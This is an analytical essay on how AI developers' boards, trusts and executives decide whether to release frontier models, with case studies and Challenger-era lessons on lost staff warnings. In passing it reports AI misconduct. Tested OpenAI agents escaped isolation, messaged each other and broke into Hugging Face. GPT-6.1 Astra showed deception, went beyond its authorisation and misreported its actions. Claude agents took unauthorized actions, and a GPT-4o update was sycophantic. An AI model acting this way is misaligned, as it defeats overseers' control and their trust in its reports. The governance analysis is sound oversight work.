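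A lot can happen inside a company before its board has reason to ask questions. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain traces the warning signs. In May, employees noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind it.

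This was testing, not a release, but the committee has authority over developing models as well as deploying them. It could presumably have ordered a halt at any of these points if it had known. It is not public whether anyone told its members. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's review of the incident would have "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". That gives the committee a role in finding out what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the committee had a chance to prevent the incident.

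Directors who don't want to rely on management can also learn from employees. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only one side of a disputed case. If they are right, the committee will hear less from the people who usually see problems first.

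The committee's members also have little time, because they are part-time directors and a frontier model can come with hundreds of pages of test results. They could get help, since the memorandum entitles the Foundation to free use of any company staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The directors could not easily use a lack of help as an excuse, because they have a contractual right to it.

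### Directors who oversee themselves

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is a weaker check because the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026, before that month's new appointment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation voted on whether to dismiss the company's directors for ignoring a danger, nearly everyone voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Altman sits on both boards, so he has a vote on the board to which the SSC belongs.

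Two rules are supposed to limit the conflict. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore the financial interests of its stockholders. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also require the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the SSC's chair.

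The first rule is demanding, but it governs what directors consider, which outsiders can rarely prove. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a reason to want a high share price, because its stake, worth nearly $200 billion in September, pays for its charitable work. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are important OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but he did not mention the Foundation's safety committee.

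OpenAI partly met the second rule on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, to the Foundation's board and to the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would observe the company's board without a vote. His appointment satisfies Delaware's wording, but California's requires one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone who was already on it in October 2025. Under that narrower reading, the committee would have gained another member with experience on the board, but an outside expert may be more useful.

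Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he can judge technical evidence for himself. He is also outspoken, and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. Kolter and Christiano are the two members best placed to object to a release, but they may not be enough to carry a committee vote.

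### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic has given part of the power over its board to people with no financial stake in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four out of seven, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for going public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company divides votes and profits among five classes of shares.

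| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
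| T | The LTBT | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which lets them choose the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders' share ceases to exist once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

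Investors who want a faster launch therefore can't vote out the directors who are delaying it. This protects careful executives and directors. But it also means that if the founders want a risky launch, only the trust's four directors can outvote them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it already allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only after enough of them leave. A formal fight would take time and attract attention, so the founders probably couldn't overrule the trust just to rush out one model. But trustees who know they can lose their powers may be more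 cautious about using them.

### If the trustees opposed a launch

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't order them to wait. They would have to persuade the board, where the four directors elected by the trustees could outvote the other three and tell the executives to stop. If those four refused, the trustees could remove them and find replacements, who would have to study the model before voting. The executives could launch the model in the meantime. As long as it ran on servers Anthropic controls, the new board could withdraw it, but any harm from the first days or weeks would already have happened.

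No published rule requires the executives to bring an ordinary release to the board first. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for the board to make such decisions. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) normally leaves the decision to the two executives. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain important actions, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. But this right applies to actions by the board, so a launch that only the executives approve might not trigger it.

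Anthropic improved the trustees' access to information in April 2026. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the RSP lets the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and requires the company to brief the trust regularly. Management can therefore no longer choose a friendly reviewer on its own, and trustees who doubt what the executives tell them can ask for an outside review. Anthropic's summary does not mention delaying a release while a review is under way. The new powers will probably be most useful when Anthropic keeps improving its models over many months, because a review of one model can influence the decision on the next.

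Anthropic describes the trust as five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When the company filed its prospectus, one seat was empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with these backgrounds may be quite capable of recognising when a chief executive is hiding something, but they would probably have to rely on others to tell them whether a test had missed a dangerous ability.

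Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's directors in one important respect, because they don't gain when Anthropic's shares rise. But the company's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier said this could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Google's and Meta's boards

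The boards of Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have no equivalent of the SSC or the LTBT. Shareholders elect all the directors, and no charity or trust can appoint any of them. Both boards could order management to hold back a model, as almost any board could. But they also oversee very large businesses in advertising and other fields, so they may never consider a particular model unless executives put it on the agenda.

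Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and controls most of its votes, so directors who blocked a release he wanted would be opposing the person who can replace them. At Alphabet, Sundar Pichai runs the company, but the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes between them. Alphabet's directors could overrule Pichai if the founders supported them, but would struggle to block a release the founders wanted.

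Anthropic's founders have a similar majority on general matters, but they can't choose most of the board, and no single founder controls their joint vote. If Anthropic's four trust-appointed directors opposed the chief executive, he could not simply replace them at the next shareholders' meeting. This is an advantage over Meta's arrangement, provided the four directors hear about the model in time to oppose its release.

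### Do these bodies constrain executives?

There is a reasonable case that board oversight affects releases. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the safety committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under OpenAI's restructuring, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it has played one. A committee can also influence releases that it never delays. If executives expect its members to ask about a weakness, they have a reason to fix it before the meeting, so a board that rarely blocks a release may still be doing its job well.

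Sceptics can explain the same record differently. Executives may meet no objections because the committee sees only what they choose to show it, or because its members avoid asking for anything expensive. Kolter's remark that nobody pushed back fits both accounts, since executives would accept the committee's requests without objecting whether they respected it or had already planned to delay the model. The events of 2023 give the sceptics some support, since they show that directors can lose when they challenge a chief executive whom employees and investors want to keep. But that board had lost trust in a person and gave the public few details, so its defeat is weak evidence about what would happen to a committee that published a specific reason for stopping a specific model.

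The sceptics have the stronger argument about information. Both companies' boards depend heavily on management to tell them what is happening, and the Hugging Face incident shows that management may not know. The evidence is too thin to settle the argument about willingness to object. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the committee he joined could meet that standard without revealing anything dangerous. OpenAI could disclose, for each of the two delays the committee requested, the launch date management had wanted and what changed before the model came out.

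## How were past decisions to release or withhold a model made?

Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for two delays, but did not say which models it delayed. Seven other decisions, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic, are better known. Three ended in a release, and in the other four the company limited or withheld a model. The public record does not confirm who was responsible for any of the seven decisions.

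The evidence about these decisions varies in quality. Anyone could see when a model became available and how it behaved. The companies have published statements, which are good evidence of what they did but weaker evidence of why. Some of the most specific claims come from sworn testimony in the 2026 Musk trial, and several of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman. There is often no evidence about the final choice.

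### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft, its main investor and partner, tested the model on users in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release, and the board had not approved the test.

People at both companies must have known something about the model's weaknesses, but the body meant to examine the evidence on behalf of both had not given its verdict. Nobody is known to have objected beforehand. The later complaints came from OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of the 2023 crisis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that nobody had told the directors about the test. They had also heard that three enhancements to GPT-4 had been through approval, when only one had.

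It is unknown who at Microsoft ordered the test or whether anyone at OpenAI agreed to it. Altman is the person most often linked to it, because it was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss him, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. But Altman could be responsible for failing to tell the directors about the test without having had any part in starting it. Whoever started it at Microsoft has attracted almost no attention.

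The release was supposed to wait for the joint board's approval but went ahead without it, so on that occasion the board had at most the power to advise, whatever its formal powers. Sharing a board may have made the lapse more likely, since staff at each company could assume that the other had obtained approval.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described the disagreement in a video deposition that the jury saw at the Musk trial. *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department considered a review unnecessary. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, according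 to a New Yorker report cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and his account didn't match Altman's, which she called a "misalignment" between the two men. According to AI Directory, a website that summarised the testimony, she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

Murati heard directly what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not what the lawyers told Altman. Even if her account is accurate, Altman might have lied, misunderstood the advice or heard something different from another lawyer. She also had a broader grievance against him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her concern that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She has since founded a competing company. But her claim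 about Kwon would have been risky to invent, because he could have contradicted it.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. This conflicts with Murati's account unless the review took place after the release. Sarkari Forms reported a third version, in which the former director Tasha McCauley connected the dispute to a launch in India. That version probably conflates the dispute with Microsoft's earlier test. A dated record from the safety board could settle most of these discrepancies, but none appears to be public.

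Molo also asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume that Molo's version was true. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right, because the people who skip a review don't know how it would have ended. Such wrongdoing is also easy to miss, since a harmless release gives outsiders little reason to investigate.

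If GPT-4 Turbo had skipped the review and done serious harm, Altman could have cited the lawyers, and Kwon could have replied that he never gave that advice. Murati could have said that she relied on the chief executive, and the members of the safety board could have said that nobody had shown them the model. Murati removed several of these excuses, including her own, by asking Kwon a question. She learned that he didn't support the exemption, so she could no longer plead ignorance, and by her account she acted on what she had learned.

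It is still unknown who gave the final approval, but this is the only one of the seven cases in which a witness has testified about how a named executive dealt with an attempt to avoid a review. Musk's lawsuit made that account public more than two years later.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its sycophantic update after someone decided that good results from user trials outweighed the Model Behavior team's doubts. It is still unknown whether Nick Turley, Sam Altman or someone else made that decision.

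The user trials gave the decision owner a respectable reason to release the model. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, someone who released the model without review would have had to defend the lack of evidence. Here the decision owner could claim to have followed the larger body of evidence, and could say that a few colleagues' sense that something was "off" was hard to weigh against measurements from real users. Thompson would probably answer that the trials measured whether people liked the model, while the testers were worried about how it behaved. The trial results are a weak excuse if the decision owner knew the difference.

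OpenAI withdrew the update and explained itself within days. It could hardly have kept quiet, because users had seen the flattery themselves. If the overruled testers had been worried about something users couldn't see, such as the model being more willing to help with a crime, outsiders might never have learned of the objection.

### GPT-2's release in stages

OpenAI had drawn criticism for the opposite choice six years earlier. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a text generator that was unusually fluent for its time, but released only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Its researchers had samples of the model's writing, but they could only predict the harm. Some outside researchers objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger or making it harder for others to study the model.

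When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it wrote "we" in explaining the decision and did not say who was responsible for it. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Each release was a new decision, and whoever made it could learn from what people had done with the smaller versions. But OpenAI could not reverse any of the releases, because it was publishing the weights.

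### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), the company kept models of this class from the public partly because Mythos was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. Anthropic's staff had most of the evidence of this ability. It isn't publicly known whether anyone inside the company argued for a wider release or for none.

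Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably approved the limited release, probably together with the chief executive. The July version of the policy had no threshold specifically for cyberattacks. If the version in force in April didn't either, the policy didn't require Anthropic to withhold Mythos because of its hacking ability. In that case, somebody chose to be more cautious than the thresholds required, and would deserve some credit if the caution was justified.

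A limited release gives some people access to a model and denies it to everyone else, and either decision can do harm. A selected organisation might misuse the model or let someone steal access to it. A hospital that was not selected might suffer an attack that it could have prevented by using Mythos to find its own weak points. Investigators could probably trace the first harm to whoever approved the organisation's access. The second would be much harder to trace, because the hospital would have to show that it could have prevented the attack with a model it never had.

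The restriction on the public lasted about two months. On 9 June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails that blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Eight days earlier, the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The new guardrails are a plausible reason for the timing, and the filing may have had nothing to do with it, but to check, an outsider would need to know who chose the date.

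Anthropic also quietly downgraded certain requests to the new model, then changed course after criticism, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported two days after the launch. Users can't object to a restriction they don't know about, so the secrecy removed a check that customers would otherwise have placed on the company. Soon afterwards, on 12 June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models.

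### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

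The evidence came from OpenAI's tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the original request without asking for further directions.

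These faults may have been connected to an improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle is more useful when the obstacle is a software bug, but more dangerous when it is a permission someone deliberately withheld. If the agent then gives an inaccurate report, the user may not find out which kind of obstacle it got around.

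Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

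Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. It is unknown whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway, or who made the decision. No public account appears to say that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended it, that Altman or a designee made it, or that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) insisted on it. Jain, the head of safety systems, spoke for the company, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't give that role the power to refuse a release.

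The framework doesn't track deception as a separate danger, but GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at the Critical level for cybersecurity, like its predecessor. A greater tendency to exceed instructions would count against approving such a model, because the safeguards have to cover attacks that nobody ordered. If the model completed the whole process, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision, unless the SSC stepped in.

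Jain's staff may have reported the results, and the engineers in charge of the model may then have decided not to ask for approval. OpenAI would then have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without anyone in its leadership formally refusing it. Each possibility implies something different about how well the company's safeguards work. If safety staff can stop a major launch by themselves, they have more power in practice than the framework gives them. If Altman stopped it on their advice, they still depend on his agreement. If the SSC had to overrule him, the process below the committee failed.

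The decision fits OpenAI's promise, after the sycophantic update, to let behavioural problems block a launch. It is some evidence that the company now takes such problems more seriously, although the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also more serious than flattery. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so any executive who approved a model that was more likely to exceed its authority would have struggled to claim they didn't know the risk.

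Reports differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont calls it a delay, while Ray reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Someone would still have to decide whether to release a delayed model, but not a scrapped one. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. The timing gave OpenAI another reason to talk about the safety concerns, though it doesn't make them less real.

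Barez welcomed the decision but added that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Baronchelli found it peculiar that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison fits the result but not the process behind it. Governments set standards for brakes, and outsiders can test a car against them, whereas OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, ran the tests and decided how much to publish about them.

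### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November, Dario Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had slowed down in several ways. Some news reports ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, described a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks applied to training. There were three separate decisions:

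| What Anthropic held back | Reason it gave | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough | When the classifiers improve |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Not disclosed |
| The first stage of training for its next model | It wanted better security for the weights and better alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

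Anthropic postponed some launches because of weaknesses in its misuse classifiers, the automated systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause on general releases, which does not rule out more limited ones.

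Anthropic's staff must have had the evidence about the classifiers, but the company is not known to have published how well they performed or what standard they missed. It is also not known who objected to the postponed launches, though outside critics were putting pressure on the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that a coalition declared it was not a safe AI lab days before its stock market debut.

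Amodei published the announcement under his own name, which makes him easier to question than the unnamed "we" of a company blog. But he also wrote "we" when describing the decisions. He begins the passage on training with "We recently decided" and names no one else (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) should have had a part in deployment decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) may have encouraged the pause or learned of it afterwards.

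Amodei's essay suggests that the decision about training was voluntary, since he wrote that it did not follow a safety or security incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was therefore a real sacrifice, and it shows that the two decision owners, if they did decide, were willing to act before a rule forced them to. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February, so critics could reasonably doubt that it would ever pause, but the delay is some evidence that it would.

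The release pause can continue without anyone acting, but to end it, someone must conclude that the classifiers now meet the standard. That person will be approving a release, and will be on record as having recently thought the safeguards inadequate. Because Anthropic hasn't published the standard, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company became more willing to accept their faults.

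This case may at least have independent witnesses. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If their access extends to the launch reviews and they are free to publish what they learn, they could report who ended the pause and on what evidence.

### Can outsiders trace refusals as easily as approvals?

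The rules in force often pointed to a different person or body from the one the public came to associate with the decision.

| Decision | Who should have decided or approved | Name most closely linked to it | Best evidence of how it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Joint safety board | Sam Altman | Press reports |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Joint safety board, if a review was needed | Sam Altman | Sworn testimony |
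| April 2025 update | No published rule | Sam Altman | OpenAI's account and staff interviews |
| GPT-2 | No published rule | OpenAI as a company | OpenAI's statements |
| Mythos Preview | RSO, probably with the chief executive | Anthropic as a company | Anthropic's stated reasons |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Chief executive or designee, possibly with the SSC | Saachi Jain | Jain's statement |
| November 2026 pause | RSO, probably with the chief executive | Dario Amodei | Amodei's essay |

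In principle, decisions to release a model should be easier to trace than decisions to withhold one. A company that follows its own rules can't release a model until somebody approves it, and that approval should leave a record. But a model can go unreleased without anyone formally refusing it, because testers report a bad result, engineers decide to start again, or an executive never gets round to approving it. Several people may each have had the power to stop the launch without needing to use it.

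In these seven cases, though, outsiders can't confirm who made the final choice in either group. They know most about how OpenAI's leaders handled GPT-4 Turbo, because a lawsuit forced former executives to answer questions under oath. Lawsuits are more likely to follow releases than refusals. People harmed by a model can sue and demand the company's records, while people who would have benefited from an unreleased model usually don't know what they missed. Kolter's testimony about the two delayed models is an exception, but he gave it in a case about something else.

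Companies also have more reason to name someone for a refusal than for a harmful approval. An executive who announces a refusal can expect some praise for caution, so Amodei had little to lose by writing about Anthropic's pause himself. A person who approved a harmful release can expect blame, and perhaps legal trouble. OpenAI never named the person who approved the April 2025 update. Outsiders are therefore likely to find a spokesperson for a refusal more easily than for a bad approval, but the spokesperson did not necessarily make the decision. Jain may have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, or may only have been the best-qualified person to explain why someone else did.

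Knowing who refused a release is useful even if the refusal did no harm. Staff deciding whether to raise a concern need to know whether people like them have ever stopped a launch, and directors need to know whether their committee had to intervene. If a company later releases a similar model, the person who held back the first one is well placed to say whether the problem was fixed.

### The decisions that outsiders never hear about

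These cases are not a representative sample. The public sees every general release but rarely learns of the objections that were overruled beforehand. It learns that a company has withheld a model only if the company announces it or an insider tells a journalist. OpenAI did not publicly confirm that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra until after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and might otherwise have let the planned release date pass without comment.

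Companies also control when they disclose a decision. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, but revealed this only around the beginning of September. The general releases that Amodei discussed in November were already on hold when he announced the hold. In both cases, the company could explain the decision together with the improvements it was making. For example, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause alongside the transfer of around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

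A company that refuses to release a model has good reasons to announce it. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread when others can see them, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that customers and the media sometimes influence companies in a similar way. If he is right, a secret pause would protect the public from one company's model but do little to influence its rivals.

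For the same reason, a company would want people to hear about its most cautious decisions. News of a decision to hold back can help it recruit, sell and influence new laws, while an account of an overruled warning mostly helps its critics. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The pause may not have caused the whole rise, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, but investors evidently did not punish the company for slowing down.

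These cases therefore don't show that developers withhold models more often than they release them over objections, or that developers have become more cautious since 2023. The refusals are mostly recent and the disputed releases mostly older, but testimony about GPT-4 Turbo took more than two years to emerge, and any similar dispute from 2026 may still be private. Google, Meta and xAI must have faced hard decisions too, but none has had to explain one in comparable detail.

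## When do warnings from staff change a decision, and when are they lost?

Staff have objected to some AI releases, but few of those disputes have become public in enough detail to trace what happened to a particular warning. Evidence from other industries is better because official investigators have questioned the people involved in disasters. The most closely studied case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

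### The night before the Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from leaking out. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. On 27 January, forecasters predicted a freezing night at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal the joints in time.

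That evening, Thiokol's staff held a teleconference with NASA managers. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued for a delay. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

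Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson went through the evidence again and gave up when they saw that the managers had stopped listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided among themselves to recommend launching. When they told NASA, one of its managers asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. McDonald kept arguing for a delay.

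Jesse Moore, the NASA official who made the final decision, knew nothing about this argument, and neither did Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Mulloy and his superior told the director of Marshall about it, but regarded it as a technical question they had already settled at their level. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the people who decided to launch were unaware of Thiokol's first recommendation and of its engineers' continuing opposition.

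Thiokol effectively had a veto, since Hardy would not overrule it. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on the control of frontier AI by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), uses the rocket launch as a model because the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" can stop the countdown. On the eve of the Challenger launch, however, managers changed Thiokol's "no" to a "yes" before the countdown reached that point. A veto gives people who want to launch a strong reason to pressure whoever holds it.

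The engineers also weakened their warning by leaving out relevant flights. Mulloy and Hardy wanted proof that cold had caused the damage on earlier flights, but the engineers compared only flights with damaged O-rings, which included a warm one. The commission later added the undamaged flights. Heat had damaged the seals on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four of the colder ones. Thiokol and NASA already had these figures, but nobody put them together that night.

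### How a warning sign becomes normal

After years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed NASA's rules before the disaster, including those on what to report to their superiors. She had expected to confirm the usual account, in which managers knew that the launch was dangerous and broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

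Vaughan traced the disaster to what she called "normalization of deviance". Early in the programme, engineers found O-ring damage that the design should have prevented. They investigated, found reasons to think the joint still had a margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The engineers who objected in January 1986 had themselves helped NASA to accept this kind of risk.

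If managers deliberately broke the rules, investigators should find and punish them. But if Vaughan is right that they didn't, punishing them would leave the cause in place, because equally conscientious successors would probably do the same. Her account still leaves room for individual responsibility, because particular people signed the papers each time NASA accepted more damage, and Thompson's criteria would apply to what each of them knew.

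Her account also fits the earlier flights better than the night before the final launch. That night, the engineers warned that the launch was outside their experience, and Mason told Lund to stop thinking like an engineer. In his own 2009 account, McDonald blamed the managers much more directly.

The same drift can happen at an AI developer even if no one hides anything. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version that Altman also described as too flattering. Staff who compare the next model with that version may conclude that the new model is no more flattering than usual. A capability threshold guards against this drift only if the company keeps the threshold fixed.

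### What bystanders can tell us about reviewers

People may also keep quiet because they think somebody else will speak. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were actually recordings. One recorded student began to choke and stammer as if having a seizure, and the experimenters measured whether the listener left the room to get help.

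Some students believed that only they could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four others could too. Those who thought they were alone were much more likely to seek help before the seizure ended. The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that the victim would have got help if the other listeners had been real and had behaved like the students.

| People who could hear the victim | Share of students who sought help | Chance that at least one listener would |
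|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

As the group grew, each person became less likely to act, and four extra listeners barely changed the victim's chances of getting help. The students who didn't seek help weren't indifferent, as many were trembling when the experimenter came in.

Later studies found a smaller effect on average. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), by Peter Fischer and colleagues, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of other bystanders reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If 60% of people would help when alone, an effect of that size would lower the figure to about 44%. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognised them more quickly.

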